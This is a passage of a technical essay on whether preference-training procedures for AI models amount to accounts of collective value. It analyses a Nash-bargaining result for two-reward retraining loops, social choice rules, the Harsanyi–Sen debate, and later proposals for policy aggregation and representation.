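The factor $g_1^{\,q}g_2^{\,1-q}$ does not depend on $\alpha$. Setting the derivative of the remaining factor's logarithm to zero gives $q/\alpha = (1-q)/(1-\alpha)$, so the unique maximum is at $\alpha = q$.

The sizes of the rewards therefore don't affect the best mixture. Even if party 1 cared a thousand times as much as party 2, the best $\alpha$ would still be $q$. The proof also doesn't use retraining, so the result holds equally for a developer who picks between two finished models by flipping a weighted coin. A separate result, that region 1's share approaches $q$ as leakage vanishes, connects the theorem to the retraining loop.

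Restricting the choice to mixtures of $P_1$ and $P_2$ matters most when a good compromise exists. If an answer C earns 4 from both rewards and both disagreement values are 0, C gives a product of 16, while the even mixture of A and B gives each party 2.5, for a product of 6.25. Nash's solution is chosen from all feasible outcomes, so with equal weights it would be C, but the theorem covers only mixtures of $P_1$ and $P_2$.

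### What the loop maximises

The large-pool update does maximise a form of Nash welfare over all outputs, but a different one. Consider

$$F(p) = \sum_i q_i \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r_i}\big],$$

the logarithm of weighted Nash welfare when each party's utility is its average *exponentiated* reward. To see that $F$ never falls, let $p_t^{(i)}(y) = p_t(y)\,e^{r_i(y)}/Z_i$ be the distribution of the samples that $r_i$ selects. The next model is the average of these distributions, with weights $q_i$. The change in $F$ over one round is

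$$F(p_{t+1}) - F(p_t) = \sum_i q_i \log \sum_y p_t^{(i)}(y)\,W_t(y).$$

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

$$F(p_{t+1}) - F(p_t) \;\ge\; \sum_y p_{t+1}(y)\,\log W_t(y) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{t+1}\,\|\,p_t\big) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The last equality holds because $W_t$ is the ratio of $p_{t+1}$ to $p_t$, so each round raises $F$ by at least the KL divergence between the new model and the old one. Since $F$ is concave in the probabilities, the loop cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not global if every output starts with nonzero probability.

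Zhao (2022), in *The Generalized Multiplicative Gradient Method for A Class of Convex Optimization Problems*, traces this algorithm to the information theorist Thomas Cover's work in the 1980s on log-optimal investment, in which an investor divides money among stocks to maximise the expected logarithm of the return. Cover's method repeatedly multiplies each stock's share by the expected ratio of its return to the whole portfolio's return. This is exactly the retraining update if outputs are the stocks, rewards are the possible states of the market, and $e^{r_i(y)}$ is stock $y$'s return in state $i$.

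Lin, Cheng and Li (2021), in *Maximum-Likelihood Quantum State Tomography by Cover's Method with Non-Asymptotic Analysis*, note that Cover's method also coincides with expectation maximisation, a standard statistical algorithm. Statisticians can use it to estimate mixture weights, or how much each of several known distributions contributes to a dataset. *Variance Reduction Methods for Dirichlet Expectations* (2026) treats one such estimation problem as a special case of log-optimal investment, while *Adaptive Alternating Minimization Algorithms* treats log-optimal investment as a special case of estimating mixture weights.

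The older literature contains results that the region analysis lacks. With finitely many outputs, the sequence of models converges to a single limit, a result Zhao credits to Csiszár and Tusnády. If $n$ outputs start out equally likely, $F$ is within $\ln(n)/(t+1)$ of its maximum after $t$ rounds. For a general starting model $p_0$ and limit $p^*$, $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_0)$ replaces $\ln(n)$. For example, if every surviving output starts out a million times less likely than it is in the limit, $F$ is within 0.14 of its maximum after 100 rounds.

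Ordinary Nash welfare depends on where each person's utility scale places zero, but not on the scale's unit. The exponential in $F$ reverses this, so adding a constant to all of one party's rewards has no effect, but multiplying them by a constant can change which outputs survive.

When rewards are very small, $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{r_i}]$ is close to the average of $r_i$, so the loop approximately maximises the weighted sum of these averages. When rewards are very large, $F$ depends mainly on how much probability each party's favourites receive. It is highest when each party's favourites receive a share equal to that party's weight, as they do under random dictatorship.

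### When a compromise disappears

The three answers now have these rewards, with an even draw between $r_1$ and $r_2$:

| Answer | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $e^{r_1}$ | $e^{r_2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommends the move | 5 | 0 | 148.4 | 1 |
| B: considerations only | 0 | 5 | 1 | 148.4 |
| C: tentative recommendation | 4 | 4 | 54.6 | 54.6 |

At the even mixture of A and B, both averages $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are 74.7. The factor for C is $54.6/74.7 = 0.73$, while A and B each have a factor of exactly 1. C therefore loses about a quarter of its share each round. If the three answers start out equally common, C falls below 1% after 13 rounds. Yet both parties would be better off with C, which gives each 4 instead of an average of 2.5.

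This happens because averaging exponentiated rewards makes the loop favor variable rewards over steady ones with the same average. A party that gets 5 half the time and 0 otherwise has an average exponentiated reward of 74.7, the same as if it got 4.31 every time. This is more than 4, so the mixture wins.

Dividing all the rewards by 5 doesn't change the parties' rankings or the relative sizes of their gains, but C now takes over completely. The middle column of the table below converts the result back into the original units.

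| Rewards multiplied by | Certain reward worth as much as the A–B mixture | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.10 | C |
| 0.5 | 3.77 | C |
| 1 | 4.31 | A and B |
| 2 | 4.65 | A and B |

The switch occurs at a multiplier of about 0.66. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the multiplier represents how consistently people choose. With the original rewards, a selector using $r_1$ picks A over C in 73% of comparisons. Dividing the rewards by 5 lowers this to 55%. Compromise therefore survives when selectors choose less consistently, even if they care just as much about the outcome. In their experiments, Falahati and colleagues divide the rewards by a temperature before selection, so a developer who changes the temperature may also change whether compromises survive.

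Suppose the parties have equal weights and favourites that are far apart, and a compromise falls short of every party's favourite by the same amount. With two parties, the compromise survives only if each party picks its own favourite over it in less than two-thirds of comparisons. With $M$ parties, the threshold is $M/(M+1)$, so with five parties a compromise could survive even if each party picked its own favourite up to 83% of the time.

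In the earlier care-home example, C is worth 0.55 to both groups. The retraining loop with a 60–40 draw ends at 72% A and 28% B, so C disappears, and rescaling both groups' utilities by any common factor doesn't prevent this. Weighted Nash welfare, applied to the same utilities without exponentiating them, gave C in 89% of answers.

Falahati and colleagues partly anticipate such cases, saying that if an output outside the two regions keeps growing, the analysis should include it as another compromise region. This covers C after the division by 5, but it does not solve the problem with the original rewards, where the loop removes C even though both parties prefer it to the final mixture.

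The assumption about outside outputs is also stronger than necessary. If the model starts with 90% A, 5% B and 5% C, C's share grows by a factor of 2.7 in the first round, to 13%. This violates the assumption, but C still vanishes in the end because the even mixture maximises $F$.

Falahati and colleagues also prove that the variance of each reward stays above roughly $a(1-a)\Delta_i^2$, which they present as preserved diversity. The variance is 6.25 for the even mixture of A and B and 0 for C alone. In this example, the variance measures how often each party gets the answer it likes least.

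### Small pools bring back majority rule

The results so far assume large pools. With pools of two candidates ($K=2$), an output's growth depends only on how often it wins comparisons averaged over the two rewards:

$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\cdot 2\sum_z p_t(z)\,\big[q\,P_1(y\succ z) + (1-q)\,P_2(y\succ z)\big],$$

where $P_i(y \succ z)$ is the chance that a selector using $r_i$ picks $y$ over $z$. If one output wins more than half of these pooled comparisons against every other output, it takes over completely. With a 60–40 draw and the original rewards, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, so B disappears.

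Larger pools protect B because a selector using $r_2$ can find it even when it is rare. If each party always picks its favourite when the pool contains it, A's long-run share solves

$$a = q\,\big[1-(1-a)^K\big] + (1-q)\,a^K.$$

For a 60–40 draw, this gives:

| Pool size | Long-run share of A |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 10 | 60% |

If a party's favourite has almost disappeared, it can recover only if the party's weight multiplied by the pool size $K$ is greater than 1. With pools of four, as on Midjourney, a party therefore needs a weight of more than 25%. A party with a weight of 5% needs pools of more than 20.

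Falahati and colleagues tested pool sizes from 16 to 1,024 in a toy version of the loop and found almost identical results for pools of 256 or more. Smaller pools changed the model more slowly. The test supports the large-pool approximation but leaves out the very small pools, where minorities are most at risk.

### Can a loop be diverse, symmetric and independent of its start?

Falahati and colleagues claim that no such loop can be diverse, symmetric and independent of its starting point. The earlier counterexample was an even draw between A and B, and the function $F$ shows why it works when pools are large.

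With only A and B available and an even draw, $F$ becomes

$$\tfrac12\log\big(1+(e^5-1)a\big) + \tfrac12\log\big(e^5-(e^5-1)a\big),$$

where $a$ is the share of A. The two expressions inside the logarithms have a constant sum, so their product is largest when they are equal, which means $a=\tfrac12$. Every starting model that includes both answers reaches this split. Adding C does not alter the result at the original reward scale, because C disappears.

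Still, pluralistic curation does not guarantee all three properties. Dividing the rewards by 5 leads the model to produce only C, which is neither party's favourite. If A has two wordings with identical rewards, their relative frequency never changes, so it depends on the starting model. With pools of two, the starting split between A and B also never changes, because each wins exactly half of the pooled comparisons.

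### Simulations in a plane

Falahati and colleagues first tested the loop on points in a plane. The two rewards were the negative squared distances from targets at (2, 2) and (8, 8). The model began as one cloud of points centred midway between the targets. In each of 50 rounds, the researchers drew 100 candidates and made 500 selections from them, allowing repeats. Using both rewards kept clusters near both targets, while using one reward collapsed the model onto that reward's target. When the researchers varied $q$, the clusters' shares followed it closely.

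The design made two clusters easier to obtain. The researchers fitted one cluster in the first nine rounds and exactly two after that, so a third cluster for compromises could not have appeared.

They also moved the targets closer together and found a transition at a distance of about 2, below which the points merged into one compromise cluster. This agrees fairly well with the maximisation of $F$. If all points start to gather midway between targets a distance $D$ apart, a point slightly off-centre, by $x$ along the line between them, has the factor

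$$e^{-x^2}\cosh(Dx) \approx 1 + \Big(\frac{D^2}{2}-1\Big)x^2.$$

With a temperature of 1, points away from the centre grow only if the distance $D$ exceeds $\sqrt2$, or about 1.4. When $D$ is 2, the predicted clusters are already 96% of the way from the midpoint to their targets.

Further simulations compared the final shares with $q$. The typical error was about 13 percentage points at a distance of 1 but under one point by a distance of 2. Other details are less reliable. The results for leakage are identical at distances of 2 and 4, which is odd because leakage should fall with distance. According to the text, outside probability also decays about ten times as fast at a distance of 8 as at 2, but the table gives nearly the same rate for both.

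### Images

The main image experiment used CIFAR-10, the ten-class dataset from the single-reward tests. In each of 25 rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and the researchers kept 2,500 for training. Each reward was proportional to a classifier's probability for one class, so each additional reward favoured another class. The researchers measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when those statistics are more alike.

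The last column below converts the reported entropy into the number of equally common classes that would produce it.

| Rewards, drawn equally often | FID | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 77.6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 64.2 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 44.5 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 35.9 | 5.4 |

More rewards clearly preserved more variety. The improvement in FID is not very surprising, because the comparison set contains all ten classes. A model that produces five of them will match that set more closely than a model that produces only airplanes, even if the individual images are no better.

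The experiments with unequal draws fit the theory poorly. With two rewards and a 30–70 draw, a proportional split would have the variety of about 1.8 equally common classes, but the trained model had 1.04, which is almost complete collapse. With a 40–60 draw, it had 2.2. Falahati and colleagues describe the pattern as partial collapse towards the dominant preference, but their large-separation limit predicts a proportional split. Small pools could explain this, since a weight of 30% is too low to survive in pools of three, while 40% is enough. Weak rewards could also explain it, because leakage eliminates a party with a weight of 30% when the reward gaps are below about 0.85.

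In an appendix, they replaced the classifier with three learned rewards: PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. FID ended at roughly 60–72 with one reward, 52–58 with two and 44 with all three. These rewards do not correspond to separate classes, so this is better evidence that mixing rewards improves quality. The benefit did not extend to preferences left out of the mixture. When they selected images using only PickScore and ImageReward, the variance of the aesthetic score collapsed about as far as with a single reward.

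### Text

In a text experiment, Falahati and colleagues retrained a small GPT-2 model with two target lengths. The reward fell by one for each word an output was above or below the target. After 20 rounds, output lengths had higher entropy when the targets were further apart, which they interpret as the model hedging between the two preferences.

The large-pool theory instead predicts that, for any positive distance between the targets, lengths between them disappear and outputs split evenly between two lengths. The entropy of that split does not depend on the distance, so rising entropy suggests that the model had not reached the limit, possibly because the researchers added new outputs to the existing pool instead of replacing it. Entropy alone also cannot distinguish two sharp peaks from a broad spread of lengths.

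The test closest to ordinary preference training used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with one reward for helpfulness and another for safety. In each of 30 rounds, the model wrote 500 responses to prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the selected ones. Selecting only for helpfulness reduced safety, and selecting only for safety reduced helpfulness. Drawing evenly on the two rewards kept both qualities at competitive levels. It also kept the text more varied, with about 60% of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 47–49% under either reward alone. Perplexity on held-out text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting that text, grew by roughly 6 with the even draw and 8–9 with a single reward.

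This is encouraging for developers who retrain small models on their own outputs, but it barely tests the theory of separate regions. A response can be both helpful and safe, so the model can satisfy both rewards with one kind of answer instead of a mixture of two. The safety reward also ranges only from 0 to 1, and without further scaling, gaps that small would make the loop behave much like selection by the weighted sum. The reported comparison was with each reward on its own, so we don't know whether adding the two rewards would have worked as well.

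## When does a training procedure amount to an account of value aggregation?

Falahati and colleagues describe the outcome of a retraining loop as a Nash bargaining solution, and other researchers describe training methods in terms of welfare or voting. Such descriptions can make three separate claims:

- the procedure behaves as if it maximised some function;
- a set of axioms singles out that function;
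- the function is the right measure of collective value.

A procedure is an account of value aggregation only if the last claim holds, and neither of the others implies it.

Any procedure that ends with the distribution $p^*$ can be described as maximising $-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$, even if a developer chose $p^*$ at random. Saying that a procedure maximises a function becomes informative when the function is defined from people's utilities rather than from the outcome, as with the function $F$ that two-reward retraining increases in every round. Even then, the mathematics doesn't determine what $F$ represents, since the same function applied to stocks is an investor's expected log return.

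Axioms narrow the choice of function, but different axioms favour different rules. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options A, B, C, four rank them A, C, B, nine rank them B, C, A, four rank them C, A, B, and two rank them C, B, A. The Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority in a cycle, elects B. Each rule has properties that the others lack, so choosing one still requires an argument that its properties matter more.

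### The dispute over Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem, which makes collective utility a weighted sum of individual utilities, comes closer than most to deriving a measure of value from axioms. Harsanyi saw it as a foundation for utilitarianism. Sen replied that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility only represents a person's preferences among lotteries and need not measure how well off they are. John Weymark developed this objection in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen Debate on Utilitarianism* (1991).

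In the care-home prompt, the compromise C has a utility of 0.55 for each group. With equal weights, its total utility is 1.10, against 1 for A or B, so C has the highest sum of the kind used in Harsanyi's theorem. Now suppose that people are cautious, so that their utility is the square root of their wellbeing. C then gives each group a wellbeing of only about 0.30, and its total wellbeing of about 0.61 is lower than that of A or B, which is still 1.

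A coin toss between A and B is worth 0.5 to each group, and both groups prefer C. But the coin toss has the higher expected total wellbeing, so a collective that maximised total wellbeing would have to choose it against both groups' preferences. Harsanyi's conditions therefore exclude this rule, which many people would call utilitarian.

Harsanyi answered that the risks people will take for something show how much it matters to them. Sen's objection is based on the fact that these risks also show how people feel about risk itself. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome argued instead that we may have no measure of a person's good apart from the one we use to weigh it under uncertainty. If so, the square root in the example describes nothing real. Fleurbaey and Mongin start from an observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions and already ranks risk-free outcomes by a sum of independently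 given utilities. Under some technical assumptions, anyone else who meets the conditions must then use a weighted version of that sum. But no such observer can exist in the care-home example, so a critic can reject the starting point.

Each reply adds a premise about what utility measures. I find Broome's the most promising for the theorem, but it does little for preference training, where the numbers come from a different source. A Bradley–Terry reward measures how consistently people choose one answer over another, which can differ from how much they care. Someone may pick the answer without a spelling mistake 99 times in 100 while hardly caring about the difference, yet split 60–40 between two pieces of advice about a parent when the choice matters a great deal to them. Calling the sum of such rewards "welfare" therefore requires a premise that neither Harsanyi nor his defenders supplied.

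### Five tests

A developer who claims that a procedure measures collective value should be able to say whose evaluations it uses. A function of annotators' utilities measures value for the annotators, whom developers have often recruited through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Conitzer and colleagues start instead from the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system will affect. If the developer can't ask them all, it could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let stakeholders elect or appoint delegates. Small children and animals would need others to represent them.

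The developer also has to explain how a unit of reward for one person compares with a unit for another. Doubling the smaller group's utilities changed the utilitarian choice on the care-home prompt from A to B, so a sum of utilities means little until someone justifies the scale. A procedure that uses only rankings or win rates avoids this problem, but we have no direct reason to believe it maximises welfare.

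The rule should cover every feasible outcome, because the best outcome in a restricted set can be worse for everyone than one outside it. The bargaining theorem for retraining, for example, applies only to mixtures of the two parties' favourites and leaves out compromises.

It also matters exactly which properties researchers have proved, because a familiar name can refer to an unfamiliar condition. Dai and Fleisig adapt Condorcet consistency to reward models by requiring the model to score one output above another when its average reward across the population is higher by some margin. This condition is closer to utilitarianism than to majority rule. If 60% of people value A one unit above B and 40% value B three units above A, the majority prefers A, but B's average reward is 0.6 units higher, so the adapted axiom can require the model to score B higher.

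Finally, training has to reach the outcome that the theory describes, and a sound reward model alone does not ensure this. An and Du describe a similar problem in auctions run by neural networks. Developers train these networks so that bidders gain little by lying, but if the search for profitable lies during training is too weak, a network can appear to meet this goal even though a stronger search would find such lies.

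| Procedure | Whose evaluations | Unit across people | Outcomes covered | What researchers have proved | Does training reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward from pooled labels | Annotators, by number of labels | Percentile among sampled answers | All, but the sample affects the ranking | Borda ranking, if scores are unrestricted | Shared parameters can reverse even unanimous preferences |
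| Weighted sum of criteria | The developer's, through criteria and weights | Depends on scaling | All | Best policy is a product of single-criterion policies | Influence can shift with each criterion's variance |
| Group rewards with a welfare function | Groups the developer recognises | Developer chooses it | All, including compromises | Properties of the chosen function, given the rewards | Evidence mostly from small or simulated tests |
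| Nash learning | Annotators, by number of labels | Uses win rates only | All, separately for each prompt | Lowest worst-case welfare loss from one comparison per person | Guaranteed only for idealised policies |
| Retraining with two rewards | Two parties, by how often each selects | Consistency of selection | Mixtures of two favourites, in the bargaining theorem | Best mixture matches the selection shares | With large pools and distinct favourites; some image tests collapsed |

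Methods that combine group rewards with an explicit welfare function come closest to an account of collective value, because people can dispute the function. However, the choice of scale and groups can determine the result. Nash learning has a stronger guarantee, but only for average welfare on an assumed common scale. A procedure that fails these tests can still be useful, since a company that trains a model to follow its own style guide needn't claim to represent anyone.

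### Ranking policies by volume

One way to avoid the problem of units is to ask how each person ranks whole policies. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) studies agents who share an environment but have different rewards. We can infer a reward function from someone's behaviour, but the same function doubled, or with a constant added, would explain that behaviour equally well, so adding up such rewards gives arbitrary results.

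Ranking every policy separately is impractical, so Alamdari and colleagues represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Together, the frequencies for all policies form a geometric shape with a measurable volume. A policy's rank for a person is the share of this volume taken up by policies the person likes no better. Rescaling the person's rewards doesn't change this rank. The max-quantile rule picks the policy whose lowest rank across people is highest. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always has a rank of at least $1/e$, or about 37%, for everyone, and that no higher figure holds in general.

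On the care-home prompt, with each group counted as one agent, the rule selects C, which ranks above 55% of policies for both groups. Multiplying either group's utilities by a thousand doesn't change this result, but adding an exact rewording of A to the options does. Policies that use A then take up more of the volume, so C ranks above only 30% of policies for the first group and 80% for the second. To restore the balance, the rule gives A in about 28% of answers and C in the rest. The method removes the dependence on units but makes the result depend on how the developer lists the options.

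In a simulation of warehouse inspections with five agents, the max-quantile rule produced a Gini index, a measure of inequality, of 0.02, compared with 0.44 for maximising the sum of rewards and 0.29 for maximising the minimum. However, Alamdari and colleagues measured inequality on rescaled rewards, while the other two rules used raw rewards, whose scales they had drawn at random. The test shows the harm that arbitrary scales can do, but a sum of rescaled rewards would have been a fairer comparison.

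Applying the method to language models would be difficult. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of agents, states and actions requires better algorithms. Volume may also be a poor measure for language models, because almost all policies over text produce gibberish. Any competent model would therefore rank near the top for everyone, and ranks would barely differ between one way of answering the care-home question and another.

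### Learning the function from past decisions

A developer could infer a welfare function from decisions that people already trust, instead of choosing one. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) suppose that a decision maker knows everyone's utilities and ranks options by a power mean of those utilities, a family of functions that ranges from the minimum through Nash welfare to the weighted sum. The task is to recover the exponent $p$, and perhaps each person's weight, from the decision maker's choices.

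Even one choice can limit the possible values of $p$, and further choices narrow the range. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the power mean of A is $0.6^{1/p}$ for positive $p$, and that of C is 0.55. A decision maker who chooses C over A therefore has a $p$ below about 0.85, which rules out the weighted sum ($p = 1$).

Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, $d$, if the weights are known, and roughly with $d\log d$ if they are not. If the decision maker's recorded choice is wrong 40% of the time, the bound on the number of comparisons is about 25 times as high as it is without errors.

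The researchers tested the method with utilities that an earlier study had estimated for 18 people involved in a food-donation service, including donors, volunteers and recipients. They simulated the welfare judgements by picking a value of $p$ and a set of weights and generating decisions from them, then checked whether the algorithm recovered both. It recovered them more accurately with more data and less noise. Because the judgements were simulated, the test doesn't show that any real official decides by a power mean.

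The approach uses the weakest of the three claims, that someone acts as if maximising a function, as the basis for measuring that function. It does not establish whether the function should be imitated. One of the simulated decision makers had a $p$ of 2.72, and functions with $p$ above 1 rank an unequal distribution above an equal one with the same total. The algorithm would learn such a function just as readily from a real official.

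### Representing people nobody asked

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) addresses the gap between the people who label data and the population. It treats training data as a sample of pairs, each consisting of one person and one issue. A mechanism uses this sample to choose a collective position on every issue, but only from the positions the model can express.

When each issue has two options, Qiu measures success by agreement, the chance that a random person's view on a random issue matches the collective one. With enough samples, agreement in the data is within $\varepsilon$ of agreement in the population for every available position. The position with the highest agreement in the data is then within $2\varepsilon$ of the best available agreement in the population. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many samples. The number needed also grows with the VC dimension, the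 largest number of issues on which the model can produce every combination of answers.

This gives a precise meaning to "representative", but the guarantee is hard to use. It assumes that the developer samples people and issues at random from the right populations, and a network with billions of parameters can have a VC dimension so large that the bound requires more labels than anyone collects. A model can also achieve high agreement while ignoring a permanent minority.

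With three or more options per issue, a version of Arrow's theorem applies. If every combination of rankings is possible, no mechanism can respect unanimity, satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, and always rank one option in a pair above the other unless opinion is evenly split. Dictatorship is not an exception here, because the mechanism treats people as interchangeable.

A model that can't express every ranking may avoid the impossibility. Qiu calls the order "A above B" privileged if, in any ranking the model can express with B above A, it can also swap the two and leave everything else unchanged. Each privileged order can be drawn as an arrow from A to B. If the arrows on any issue form a cycle through at least three options, the impossibility holds. For each pattern without such a cycle, Qiu constructs at least one case in which a mechanism meets all the conditions. But a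 model's inability to express some ranking is no reason to think the ranking it does produce is fair.

### What agreement would settle

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a conversation. There are $N$ agents, both human and AI, and $M$ objectives, each of which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, any two of them expect nearly the same value for each objective. Nayebi proves that in the worst case this takes at least on the order of

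$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, where $\varepsilon$ is the disagreement they will tolerate. Doubling the number of agents quadruples the bound, and doubling the number of objectives doubles it. The bound holds even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that developers should seek agreement on a short list. The bound favors a short list, but it grows only linearly with the number of objectives, so it becomes exponential only if the list is exponentially long. For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi gives an example with only two agents and one objective in which the estimated number of steps far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. That estimate is an upper bound for a particular protocol, so it doesn't rule out a faster one.

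The larger limitation for value aggregation is that agreeing on an answer's scores does not settle whether the model should give it. Two groups could agree that answer A scores 0.9 for guidance and 0.2 for openness and still disagree about whether the model should give that answer. Nayebi notes that an objective can instead record whether an action is best according to some utility function. But then someone has already chosen the utility function, and an account of aggregation was supposed to explain that choice.

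### Are preferences the right material?

All the tests so far take people's evaluations at face value. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences leave out much of what values contain, including the reasons behind a choice and the possibility that two goods can't be measured on a common scale. They would align a system with standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and have its stakeholders negotiate those standards.

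In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that because people in a plural society hold different beliefs about value, developers owe those affected by a system a justification they could accept. They propose aligning systems with principles that emerge from a fair process.

On the care-home prompt, we can't tell from a vote for A whether the annotator trusts care homes, likes firm advice or was impressed by the tone. A standard for advisers might require the model to ask what the father wants, even if annotators find the question tiresome. The father also deserves consideration, although he neither wrote the prompt nor labelled the answers. If this objection is right, a procedure could pass all five tests on preference data and still fail to measure collective value.

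*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly construct their preferences while expressing them. People favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. After choosing between two options, they often value the chosen one more than before, especially if their initial preference was weak.

A system can change its users' preferences, which is a problem for any function that a developer computes from current preferences. Suppose that 60% of users prefer A, and after a year of reading recommendations of A, 80% do. Measured approval has risen by 20 points without any improvement in the answers. Kanwal and Tran would therefore judge a system by how it changes people's preferences, asking among other things whether people endorse the changes on reflection and whether the system manipulated them. They accept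 that some deliberate shaping, such as moral education, is legitimate. But people disagree about which shaping is legitimate, so the proposal still needs a way to settle disagreements.

Conitzer and colleagues' case for social choice addresses much of this. The theory covers approvals, grades, probabilities and judgements about whether propositions are true, as well as preferences between outputs. People could also give feedback on whole conversations or on published principles. Replacing preferences with a written constitution leaves open who writes it and how to combine their views. Conitzer and colleagues expect a deliberate procedure to be fairer, to make fewer factual mistakes because diverse people notice different things, and to win wider acceptance.

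The reply is a convincing defence of social choice theory, since negotiators who can't agree will need some rule. It is much weaker as a defence of training on pooled clicks, because clicks don't record people's reasons or any change of mind after discussion.

Conitzer and colleagues warn that when people's reasons are collected, the combined judgements can be logically inconsistent. Suppose everyone agrees that the model should recommend the care home exactly when the father needs nursing at night and the home provides it. One person believes both conditions hold, another believes only that he needs the nursing, and a third believes only that the home provides it. Two of the three accept each condition, but only the first person accepts the recommendation. The developer has to decide whether people vote on the reasons or on the conclusion, and that choice determines the model's answer.
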